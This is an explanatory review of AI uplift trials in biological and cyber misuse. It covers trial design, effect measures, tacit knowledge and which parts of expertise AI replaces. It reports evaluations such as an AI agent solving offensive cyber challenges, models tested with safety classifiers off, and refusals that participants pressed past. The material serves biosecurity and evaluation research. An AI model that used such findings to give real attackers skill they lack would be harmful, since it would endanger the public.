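# Which parts of expertise AI replaces in biological and cyber misuse

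## What uplift trials measure and what expertise consists of

In research on AI misuse, uplift is the difference between what a person achieves on a task with AI and without it. Most of this research concerns biological weapons and attacks on computer systems. In both fields, a lack of skill has kept many would-be attackers from getting far, but AI models can now do a good deal of what skilled people do. In an uplift trial, researchers recruit volunteers, give only some of them AI, set everyone the same safe stand-in for a dangerous task, and compare the results.

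Comparing success rates with and without AI shows whether AI helped, but not which part of an expert's ability it supplied or which part the unsuccessful participants still lacked. Defenders need to know both. Suppose that success rises from 10 per cent without AI to 20 per cent with it in both a laboratory trial and a programming trial. In the laboratory trial, the AI supplied facts, and the participants who still failed lacked manual skill. In the programming trial, the AI wrote the code, and the participants who still failed didn't notice that it was faulty. The next model probably won't make up for a lack of manual skill, so defenders have reason to watch the places where people can practise. But it may stop writing faulty code, so defenders would be unwise to count on those faults. They would do better to invest in measures that work whatever the attacker's skill, such as promptly fixing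 known software flaws.

A single average across all participants and questions can hide whom AI helps and at what stage. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 157 people that the research institute RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. The novices' gain was largest on the opening questions of each attack. RAND's researchers interpret this as "onboarding" uplift, some mixture of basic skill and motivation to continue, rather than an "execution" boost across every task. Most of the estimates were statistically insignificant, so the pattern needs further testing.

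### How a trial works

Most trials study novices, but each research team sets its own definition of the word. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a project of Amazon and Nemesys Insights, sets a minimum and maximum level of education for each kind of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Its biology novices had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Its nuclear novices needed no background and could have taken at most two courses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) counts as a novice anyone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Yet 47 of its 57 participants had a scientific or technical background and could program in Python, which matters when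 judging how much skill the AI had to supply. Experts, who have trained and practised in the field, appear in these studies to provide scores for comparison with the novices' or to judge the novices' work.

Participants in the control arm work without AI. They usually have the ordinary internet, because a search engine already helps a great deal and the trial is meant to measure what AI adds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial by the research organisation Active Site, which randomly assigned 153 people, 76 to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus leading AI models. Control participants could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, while filters on the devices and the network blocked AI models. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so AI access is the likely cause of a difference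 in their results.

Keeping control participants from using AI has become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, points out that search engines now put AI-written answers above their results and that people can consult a chatbot at home. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants use a search view without AI summaries. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use. Such use tends to make the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift.

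The third ingredient is an outcome, which the researchers count or score. Biological trials test either wet-lab or in silico work. Wet-lab work takes place in a physical laboratory with liquids and living cells, as in the Active Site trial. In silico work takes place on a computer and ranges from answering difficult questions to running design software. Cyber trials often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the participant breaks into a practice system with deliberate weaknesses and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag, to prove success. Gupta and colleagues used a written plan, which specialists scored for accuracy and completeness without knowing whether its writer had used AI.

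*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. It distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, which shows in what people can describe, from "real uplift", which shows in what they can carry out. A trial that ends with a document cannot detect a shortage of manual skill, because participants don't have to do anything by hand.

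It also matters whether the AI is a chatbot or an agent. An agent can run tools and do work that a chatbot would only explain to the person doing it. Some researchers add an AI-alone run, in which the model does the task with little or no human help. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using models, which means that the novices were not getting the best help available. Participants may also lack the skill of getting that help, which is called elicitation.

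### How researchers state uplift

In an invented trial with 100 people in each arm, 20 succeed without AI and 30 succeed with it. Subtracting the success rates gives an uplift of 10 percentage points, and dividing 30 per cent by 20 per cent gives a risk ratio of 1.5. "Risk" here means the chance of success; the name comes from medicine, where the outcome was usually an illness. The odds ratio compares successes with failures in each arm. The odds are 30 to 70 (0.43) with AI and 20 to 80 (0.25) without it, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.71.

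The three measures diverge as success becomes rarer or more common. The rows below use invented numbers and all have the same risk ratio.

| Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Percentage points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.52 |
| 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.71 |
| 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 30 | 1.5 | 6.00 |

A 50% relative increase in successes can mean one extra success per hundred people or thirty. For a threat model, the percentage-point increase is usually the figure to start from, because multiplying it by the number of people who might try gives the number of additional people who would succeed. Readers often misread an odds ratio of 6 as meaning that people are six times as likely to succeed.

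The Active Site trial shows the same thing with real data. In a task on keeping cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the control arm. That difference can be expressed as 13.5 percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.25 or an odds ratio of about 1.8. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6 per cent of the time. On the trial's main outcome, a sequence of three tasks, 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data includes both a large loss and a large gain from AI.

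Headline figures from different trials may be ratios of different things. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is a ratio of scores on test questions. Aguirre and colleagues report that novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, which is a ratio of times that covers only the people who finished. These two figures cannot be ranked against each other or against 0.79.

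*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that organizations use "uplift" in different ways. RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK institute for help to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI at times for the improvement of one model over another. The paper avoids the word as its main label on the grounds that it presupposes an improvement, when AI may leave performance unchanged or make it worse. The term does no harm if readers remember that uplift, taken as a plain difference, can be zero or negative. Whichever term is used, it is worth following the paper's recommendation to avoid vague claims by stating who the participants were, what AI they had, which outcome was measured, over what period and against what comparison, and how large and how uncertain the effect was.

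Gupta and colleagues distinguish generative uplift, the gain when a person starts a plan with AI, from revisionist uplift, the gain when a person improves an existing plan with AI. Someone with a draft has already found the basic facts, so the remaining help is more likely to be criticism and correction.

### The six components

A component of expertise is one separable part of what a skilled person brings to a task. Labour economics has a similar idea. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, uses an earlier definition of skill as a "worker's endowment of capabilities for performing various tasks". These capabilities belong to the person rather than the task, and one task may draw on several of them.

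Six components of expertise cover most of what the biological and cyber studies address. A school science club trying to find out whether a local stream is polluted would need all six.

Factual knowledge is what a good textbook holds, such as which substances farm run-off contains and what level of each is normal. Domain judgement, also called intuition, means knowing what matters, what to try next and when a result is wrong. A reading ten times higher than yesterday's might mean a spill, but an experienced person first suspects a dirty probe and cleans it before reporting one. Tool use is the ability to choose, install and operate a field's instruments or software, such as picking, calibrating and running a suitable meter. Code fluency is the ability to write, read and repair programs, such as a short script that cleans up the readings and graphs them.

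Cross-platform knowledge is a working familiarity with many different systems, where one specialist usually knows a few. If the club has borrowed three data loggers from three manufacturers, each with its own file format and software, somebody has to be able to work with all three. This knowledge matters more in cyber work than in biology, since a single organisation's network may contain many kinds of machine. Hands-on skill is physical skill learned through practice, such as filling a sample bottle in moving water without stirring up the mud.

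These parts of expertise overlap somewhat. Someone who repairs a broken software installation is using tools and reading code at once, and much domain judgement consists of facts that a person has met so often that they no longer have to look them up. The division is still useful because AI can affect the parts differently. A chatbot can state the normal level of a substance or write a script, but it cannot do physical tasks such as holding a bottle.

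AI substitutes for a component when success no longer depends on how much of it the person has. If club members who have never programmed use AI to produce graphs as good as those of the one member who can program, the AI has substituted for code fluency. A difference between two arms is not enough to establish this; the trial has to compare people with more and less of the component. The bottleneck is the component or stage that currently limits success, and it can move. Once the graphs are easy, the club's findings may still be worthless because the bottles are full of mud. A trial can therefore show no overall uplift even though AI has substituted for an entire component, because the participants got stuck at the next one.

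AI can substitute for expertise without the user learning anything. Wiles and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 573 management consultants, who attempted three data science tasks outside their own skills. The group with access to ChatGPT and training in its use scored higher than the control group but lower than professional data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better than the control group at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. The researchers compare the model to an exoskeleton, which strengthens the wearer only while it is worn. An attacker who relies on AI in this way can begin sooner than one who has to study, but loses the ability if the provider closes the account.

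### Tacit knowledge

Two of the six components, domain judgement and hands-on skill, contain a great deal of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down. The term goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished tacit knowledge that people could put into words from tacit knowledge that resides in the body or in a group. Collins also held that everyday tasks require tacit knowledge. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) recounts the example of a bread machine, which takes some tacit knowledge to use even with a manual.

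Revill and Jefferson carried the classification over to biological weapons, and Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, set out the resulting definitions:

- Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so, because they cannot manage it, do not want to or find it impractical. The habit of suspecting the probe before the stream is an example.
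- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do and words cannot pass on. The learner has to practise, often beside someone who already has the skill.
- Communal tacit knowledge arises between specialists from different disciplines who work together, and exceeds what they know separately.

The division matters for AI because weak tacit knowledge is accessible to language models. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in mathematics tutoring. The researchers showed GPT-4o real exchanges in which a child had made a mistake, along with replies from novice and expert tutors, and had it write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. People with no experience of tutoring mathematics then studied those steps and replied to new mistakes. Their replies were closer to the experts' than those of people who had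 studied the experts' own account of their method. GPT-4o also graded the replies, and the researchers checked its grades against those of experienced human tutors. Tutoring mathematics is very different from laboratory work, but the result shows that a language model can put some tacit knowledge into words.

A model can describe a movement and comment on a photograph of the outcome, but a person must still practise to gain somatic knowledge. The trials provide very little evidence about communal knowledge, because participants in the Active Site and Los Alamos studies worked alone.

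The case for taking the somatic and communal kinds seriously is largely historical. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, showed that states with money and scientists often failed because they lacked know-how and good organisation. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies that work to AI. In one case, a plant in Kazakhstan was to produce a Soviet weapon designed by a Russian institute. The plant received detailed protocols and samples but took five years to succeed. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and fitting the procedure to local equipment and conditions took three additional years of experiments. Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that written instructions, from an AI or anyone else, record only part of what their writers know, and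 that a beginner cannot tell when such instructions are wrong.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think that this line of argument has made laboratory inexperience look safer than it is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), they keep the division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal, but consider the time each skill takes to learn more useful for judging risk. Their scale runs from routine work to expert judgement.

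| Skill | What it involves | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual technique | Separate movements with a clear sign of success, such as measuring out small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a workflow | Following a protocol in order and on time, with no step missed | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting known problems that have documented remedies | Weeks to months |
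| Optimising a protocol | Adjusting it to the equipment, scale or conditions of one laboratory | Months to years |
| Diagnosing novel failures | Working out what went wrong when no document covers it | Years |

On this view, "tacit knowledge" covers both skills that a teenager can learn in a summer and skills that take a career, so the category as a whole looks harder to master than the part a simple attack would require. The scale places manual technique at the easy end and domain judgement, much of which can in principle be put into words, at the difficult end. It therefore contradicts the natural assumption that manual technique is the hardest part of expertise for AI to replace and so the strongest barrier.

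The learning times are estimates by people with about sixty years of combined laboratory experience, and nobody has measured them in a trial. Jia and colleagues argue that many people can learn the basic skills, citing the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, an engineering biology contest. Jefferson and colleagues had earlier used the same contest to argue the reverse. They noted that senior scientists guide the teams closely and that students already trained in biology do most of the bench work, and they quoted one team member who gave up on laboratory work because there was no time to learn the basics. iGEM shows that students learn quickly when they have teachers, which supports the estimate of "days with supervision" much more strongly than the estimate of "weeks without".

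This reflects different assumptions about the attack. Ouagrham-Gormley has in mind a weapon that survives scale-up, storage and delivery, while Jia and colleagues have in mind the simplest route to harm, for which they believe foundational skills suffice. The role of missing tacit knowledge in novices' failures in recent trials is disputed, because Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given the Active Site participants wrong advice.

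### Stages, and obstacles that are not expertise

A stage is one step of a task. Stages follow one another in time, whereas components lie side by side within each stage, and the same component may turn up in several. The science club's project looks like this:

| Stage | Components it calls on | What it needs besides expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to measure and where | Factual knowledge, domain judgement | The landowner's permission |
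| Collecting the water | Hands-on skill | Bottles, volunteers, a free Saturday |
| Measuring | Tool use, hands-on skill, domain judgement | A meter and the money for it |
| Combining the records | Code fluency, cross-platform knowledge | A computer |
| Deciding whether the result is real | Domain judgement, factual knowledge | Someone willing to go back and repeat the work |

Researchers can record the stages participants complete far more easily than the components of expertise they use. In the Active Site trial, the AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, which shows that AI helped at nearly every step but not what kind of help it gave. At Los Alamos, ten people attempted a three-day laboratory procedure. On their first attempt, one failed on the first day and five of the remaining nine failed on the second, when they had to grow a culture, measure it with an instrument and judge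 when it was ready. A participant who failed that day might have lacked steady hands, familiarity with the instrument or an understanding of the reading, but the pass-or-fail record is the same in each case. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. This shows where a participant fails, but researchers still have to examine the work within that segment to identify the missing component.

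Marris and colleagues write that the stages of weapons development (research, small-scale production, large-scale production and testing) each require different people in different teams, and that progress from one stage to the next is far from smooth. Help with one stage may therefore make little difference if the attacker fails at a later one.

Materials, money, access, time, motivation and collaborators, listed in the table's right-hand column, all help decide whether an attack succeeds, but none of them is expertise. They are easy to confuse with expertise because framework documents often list them together. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, include a resource acquisition stage that covers raw materials, equipment and human resources. Knowing which material to get is expertise, but being able to get it is not. The Active Site trial separated the two. Participants had a fully equipped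 laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, so access and time were not obstacles, but they had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The results therefore describe people who already have a laboratory and the time to use it, and don't show what AI might do for someone who has neither.

These obstacles also interact with expertise. A shortage of materials raises the skill an attacker needs. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that export controls force a covert programme to buy from many sources. Working with the ill-matched parts then takes more research and experiment, which exposes gaps in knowledge that a well-supplied programme might never have noticed. AI can also affect motivation. If part of the onboarding uplift in RAND's cyber trial came from encouragement, AI changed the participants' persistence as well as their ability, and a researcher who records only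 correct answers will attribute the whole uplift to skill.

A threat model connects the two columns. It is a structured account of who might attack, what they need, what stops them and how likely they are to succeed. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift is clearly defined only within a threat model. They suggest that for a lone, unskilled person who wants to cause a public disturbance, the measure might simply be whether a participant can complete a procedure with limited and inferior supplies. For someone who needs a certain quantity of a purified substance, it would be the yield of a safe proxy. A trial that counts completions would suit the first case but could badly mislead about the second, because a participant may finish every step and still produce too little.

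## Designing a trial that can tell the components apart

### The substitution test

To find out whether AI substitutes for a skill, researchers need four groups, rather than the two in an ordinary uplift trial: skilled people with AI, skilled people without it, unskilled people with AI, and unskilled people without it. AI substitutes for the skill to the extent that the gap in success rates between skilled and unskilled people is smaller with AI than without it. If the gap with AI is zero and a fair number of people succeed, the skill no longer helps people who have AI.

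The narrowing of the gap, D0 − D1, always equals the uplift of the unskilled minus the uplift of the skilled, so readers can calculate it from two published uplifts. On the easiest attack in RAND's cyber trial, Aguirre and colleagues found uplifts of 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. The gap therefore narrowed by 13 points, as one would expect if the AI were replacing some technical skill. How much of the skill it replaced depends on how large the gap was without AI. A 13-point narrowing would almost close a 15-point gap but leave most of a 50-point gap.

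This is weak evidence, partly because the estimates were generally not statistically significant. A difference between two uplifts is also harder to measure than a single uplift. If RAND's 157 participants had split evenly into the four groups and half of each group had succeeded, the 95 per cent margin of error would have been about 16 points either way for the overall uplift and about 31 points for the narrowing. A 31-point margin is far too wide to establish a 13-point change. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many participants, so a trial would need about four times as many to measure substitution as precisely as uplift.

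A ceiling effect among skilled participants would produce the same figures. If 95 per cent of technical participants could finish the attack without AI, their success rate could rise by no more than 5 percentage points, however much the AI helped them. The success rates below are invented.

| What happened | Unskilled: without AI → with AI | Skilled: without AI → with AI | D0 | D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
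| AI replaced part of the skill | 20% → 38% | 40% → 45% | 20 | 7 |
| The skilled reached a ceiling | 60% → 78% | 95% → 100% | 35 | 22 |
| AI helped everyone equally | 20% → 30% | 40% → 50% | 20 | 20 |
| AI helped the skilled more | 20% → 22% | 40% → 60% | 20 | 38 |
| Nearly everyone failed | 0% → 1% | 2% → 2% | 2 | 1 |

Partial replacement and a ceiling effect both give uplifts of 18 and 5 points here, so we need the underlying success rates to distinguish them. When nearly everyone fails, D1 is close to zero because the task was too hard.

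The word "technical" also covers too much. Someone with a technical background probably reads code more easily than a novice, has installed more software, knows more kinds of system and has spent more time with chatbots. A smaller gap could come from any of these, so it would support the claim that AI replaces something technical people have, but not that it replaces code fluency.

AI can also widen the gap between more and less skilled teams. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report by the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a capture-the-flag contest. It reports a speed advantage from AI of 1.4 times across all teams and 4.1 times among elite teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The teams were not assigned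 at random, so those with agents may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that AI can make a skill more valuable.

Comparing the statistical significance of the two gaps instead of their size can also mislead. Hong and colleagues checked whether nonverbal reasoning predicted success in the cell-culture task of the Active Site trial. The odds ratio was 1.95 (95 per cent interval 1.11 to 3.44) in the control arm and 1.84 (0.94 to 3.62) in the AI arm. Only the control result was significant, but the two ratios are nearly equal, and a direct test found no sign that AI's effect depended on reasoning ability (P = 0.90). The difference in significance is therefore not evidence that AI made reasoning ability unimportant.

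### Four ways to isolate a component

The substitution test requires participants with different skills. To separate code fluency from biological knowledge, a trial would need programmers who know no biology, biologists who cannot program, people with both skills and people with neither. Comparable groups are hard to find because skills tend to occur together and people with different careers also differ in other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to a short course in one component, but this only works for skills that people can learn in the time available.

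Besides their 47 programmers, Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy. But these ten answered written questions while the programmers did coding and other long tasks, so any difference between the groups could come from the people or from the work. Experts can also cost too much to recruit. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies, mostly randomised controlled trials (RCTs). One of them, who studied legal work, had recruited law students because practising lawyers charged too much. Nobody can recruit real attackers, so even a well-chosen group of novices may differ from them in motivation and persistence.

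Varying the tasks needs fewer participants, because the same people can attempt all of them. Researchers can supply one component to everybody and check whether the uplift remains. If both arms receive a correct written procedure, for example, any remaining uplift must come from something other than AI writing the procedure. Researchers can also plant an obstacle that calls for one component. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest time limits, incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples. A mislabelled sample tests almost only domain judgement, since a participant can follow every instruction correctly and still go wrong unless they notice something suspicious about the result.

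The weakness of this approach is that tasks differ in difficulty as well as in the skills they require. A larger uplift on a coding task than on a laboratory task may mean only that more people were already close to succeeding at the coding task. Task order also matters. Active Site's participants chose what to work on, some tasks opened only after they had passed others, and the tasks became available on different dates. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate these influences from AI's effect on any single task.

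A third method varies the interface, giving one group a model as a chatbot and another the same model as an agent. If the agent group does much better, the chatbot users had good enough advice available but could not carry it out, which suggests that they lacked skill in tool use or code fluency. If both groups do equally badly, the model probably lacked the knowledge or judgement. The method suits computer work far better than laboratory work, where a person must still do the pipetting unless the agent can control a robot.

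A trial can isolate the effect of the interface only if the model stays the same, and so far the two have tended to change together. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reran RAND's challenges with Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic. It solved each of them in under an hour with little human guidance, whereas participants with chatbots had almost never finished the harder ones in eight hours. The agent's ability to run its own commands could explain the difference, but the models were also newer. The Los Alamos researchers had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In early sessions, their volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which they found distracting and which gave repeated instructions to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. The final study used text and a different model, and either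 change could explain why the trouble seemed to go away.

The fourth method, tracing failures, needs no additional participants. Researchers read the transcripts and notebooks and look for the first mistake that made success impossible. Rodriguez and colleagues did this for one Active Site task, in which participants had to choose materials from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then assemble them at the bench. According to the original records, 56 people in the AI arm requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the bottleneck.

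The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested the right items along with others, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their final attempt and another four chose a method that could not work. That left 29 who could have succeeded through their bench work, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. The true rate for the whole group may be lower, since people who chose badly might also have been less skilled at the bench. Tracing can show where an attempt went wrong, but not what would have happened next if that step had gone right.

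Asking participants what helped them is a poor substitute for tracing, because people may not notice which part of their work the AI has improved. Zhang and colleagues' novices most often named explanations (35 per cent) and finding information (25 per cent) as the most useful kind of help, and only 12 per cent named error detection. But when a language model that was not told who had used AI classified the written answers, the correction of major errors differed noticeably between the arms, and independent explanation did not. AI raised the share of answers containing such a correction, though the estimate was very imprecise, ranging from 6 to 67 percentage points.

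### Adding AI-alone runs and unaided experts

Running the AI alone helps show what the human contributes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone scored 0.492 on a set of molecular biology questions, while novices with AI scored 0.253. The models had the required knowledge and judgement, but the novices failed to get it out of them or didn't trust it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. The novices added something there, though a few had found some of the questions posted online.

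An AI-alone score depends on how much computing the model can use. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two practice networks, one requiring 32 steps and the other 7. Each doubling of the computing budget brought roughly the same additional progress, and the researchers saw no levelling off. A model that stalls on a small budget may therefore get further with a larger one.

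Experts without AI provide a benchmark for novices, but measuring substitution also requires experts with AI. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices scored 0.051 on a test of virology troubleshooting without AI and 0.277 with it, while experts without AI scored 0.222. The gap without AI, D0, was thus 0.171, and novices with AI outscored experts without it. These scores don't give D1, the gap when both groups have AI. If AI raised the experts' score to 0.5, the gap would grow to 0.223, and expertise would matter more than before. The novices' result is still important for a threat model because it suggests that more people can reach a level that once took training. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so a comparison with novices who had longer would partly reflect the extra time.

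### How trials go wrong

The most damaging problem has been the floor effect, in which a task is so hard that almost everyone fails. The Active Site team planned for 18.8 per cent of the control arm and 40.4 per cent of the AI arm to complete the three core tasks. It based these figures on pilot simulations, in which success rates on the first task were 53 per cent without AI and 58 per cent with it. The rates were 58.5 and 85.5 per cent on the second task, and 42 and 63 per cent on the third. Multiplying them gives 13 per cent without AI and 31 per cent with it for all three tasks, but the team planned for higher rates because it assumed that people who succeeded at the first task would be more likely to succeed at the third. About 75 people per arm would then give the trial a 90 per cent chance (its statistical power) of detecting a difference that large, if it existed.

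Fewer than 7 per cent of the control arm finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would mean a rise from roughly 7 to 12 per cent, so the trial would have missed a near-doubling of success almost two-thirds of the time.

The difficulty was partly deliberate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the conditions were made very challenging to see whether AI would help. If most people succeed without AI, a trial has little room to show uplift. This happened in the Los Alamos pilot, where three of the five control participants finished within two attempts (staff had helped those who got stuck). A useful task has to be hard for the control arm but achievable for the AI arm, and small pilots are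 a poor guide to that level of difficulty.

Long sequences of tasks make floor effects more likely and can hide substitution completely. Suppose AI raises success at the first stage from 50 to 100 per cent, but only 10 per cent of those who get through can pass the second. The proportion who finish rises from 5 to 10 per cent. In a trial the size of Active Site's, that is about eight people instead of four. AI would have fully replaced whatever the first stage required, but the main result would probably be "no significant difference". For the same reason, we can learn little about which skills chatbots could replace from the harder attacks in RAND's trial, which almost nobody completed with or without a chatbot.

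Poor elicitation makes AI look like a worse substitute than it is. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models, yet 40 per cent of the AI arm never uploaded a photograph of their work, and some barely used the models. Researchers can spot the problem by reading usage logs or comparing participants with an AI-alone run. More training would help, but it would also change what the trial measures. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies mix up how well people use AI today with how well they would use it after several more years of practice. Safety decisions about a model that will remain available for years depend on the second.

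Refusals can cause a similar mistake. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. When Zhang and colleagues ran models alone on a long virology task, they scored each refusal as zero. A low score may therefore reflect a safeguard rather than a lack of ability, and someone using a model without that safeguard would not face the same barrier. The Active Site trial avoided part of this problem by using models with their safety classifiers switched off. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which safeguards were active in a test and how much any refusals affected the results.

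In the same virology task, the researchers also made the mistake of giving both arms the published paper on which the task was based. AI raised scores on the other seven sets of questions and tasks, but on this one the control arm scored 0.582 and the AI arm 0.534, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, AI helped on the other sets largely by finding the right knowledge, which everyone already had in this task. The human participants were also missing part of the instructions, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. The researchers could have tested it by giving the paper to a random half of each arm.

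Finally, models can change before a trial finishes. The Active Site trial ran from late June to late August 2025, and its AI arm gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so it measured the effect of a changing set of models. Providers also alter models without announcing it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was preparing a cyber study, noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name had not changed, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. To avoid this, researchers need the provider to agree to keep a fixed version available until the study ends. Even then, the results can go out of date quickly. RAND published its cyber trial on 28 May 2026 and a follow-up, in which an agent solved every challenge, on 25 June.

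### Time, money and staff

In February 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from the Active Site trial, written by a researcher who had worked on it. The trial cost $1.9 million, or roughly $12,000 per participant. The researcher compares this with the estimated costs of two well-known sets of biology test questions, $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and argues that finding staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and they had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit 153 volunteers before it could begin.

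Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The post therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, testing each new model more quickly in between, and using the trials to check how well those quicker tests work. This would be reasonable only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not work for models whose weights anyone can download. Since safeguards can take months to build, the post also urges companies to start building them before a trial shows they are needed.

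Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts would be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. This is a problem for the substitution test, which needs skilled participants in both arms. But most of the costs are fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. A team with a limited budget may therefore find it more practical to compare a chatbot with an agent than to recruit a second skill group, though splitting the AI arm in two leaves fewer participants for each estimate.

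### Checking a published claim

Someone reading that AI replaces a particular skill, or fails to, can check the following.

- **The four success rates.** Look for skilled and unskilled people, each with and without AI. Without all four, the study may show uplift, or novices matching unaided experts, but it cannot show how far the gap has closed.
- **Floors and ceilings.** Rates close to 0 or 100 per cent leave no room for a gap to show.
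- **Uncertainty about the narrowing itself.** One significant result and one non-significant result do not establish a difference between them.
- **What "skilled" means.** A degree or a job title usually covers several components, and often familiarity with AI as well.
- **What the researchers supplied.** A key document, a stocked laboratory or help from staff takes a component out of the test.
- **The AI that people actually had.** The model version, the interface, the safeguards and the users' training all affect the result, and any of them may have changed partway through.
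- **Where people failed.** If nobody examined the transcripts or notebooks, a claim about the remaining bottleneck is largely a guess.
- **The date of testing.** As models improve, a finding that AI could not replace a skill goes out of date sooner than a finding that it could.

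## Biology on a computer: factual knowledge, planning and judgement

Answering technical questions, planning an experiment or working out why one failed takes factual knowledge and domain judgement but no hands-on skill. In 2024, researchers detected almost no benefit from giving people AI for this kind of work. By 2026, novices with AI were outscoring unaided experts on several tests. But PhD-level biologists with AI still wrote plans with serious mistakes, which neither they nor the AI had caught.

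### The plan-writing trials of 2024

Two trials published in 2024 asked people to plan a biological attack on paper and then graded the plans. In one, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND compared plans by 36 people, some with AI and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference. Average scores were slightly lower with one of the two models tested and slightly higher with the other. Participants used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so safeguards may partly explain the result.

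OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, was larger, with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the accuracy of answers was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 higher for students with it. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 higher for students. None of these gains was statistically significant.

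OpenAI's trial tested both experts and students with and without AI, so it is one of the few to which the substitution test applies. The students' uplift in accuracy was 0.63 lower than the experts', so AI widened the gap between them, whereas substitution would have narrowed it. However, the gains are so small and uncertain that even the direction of this difference could be wrong.

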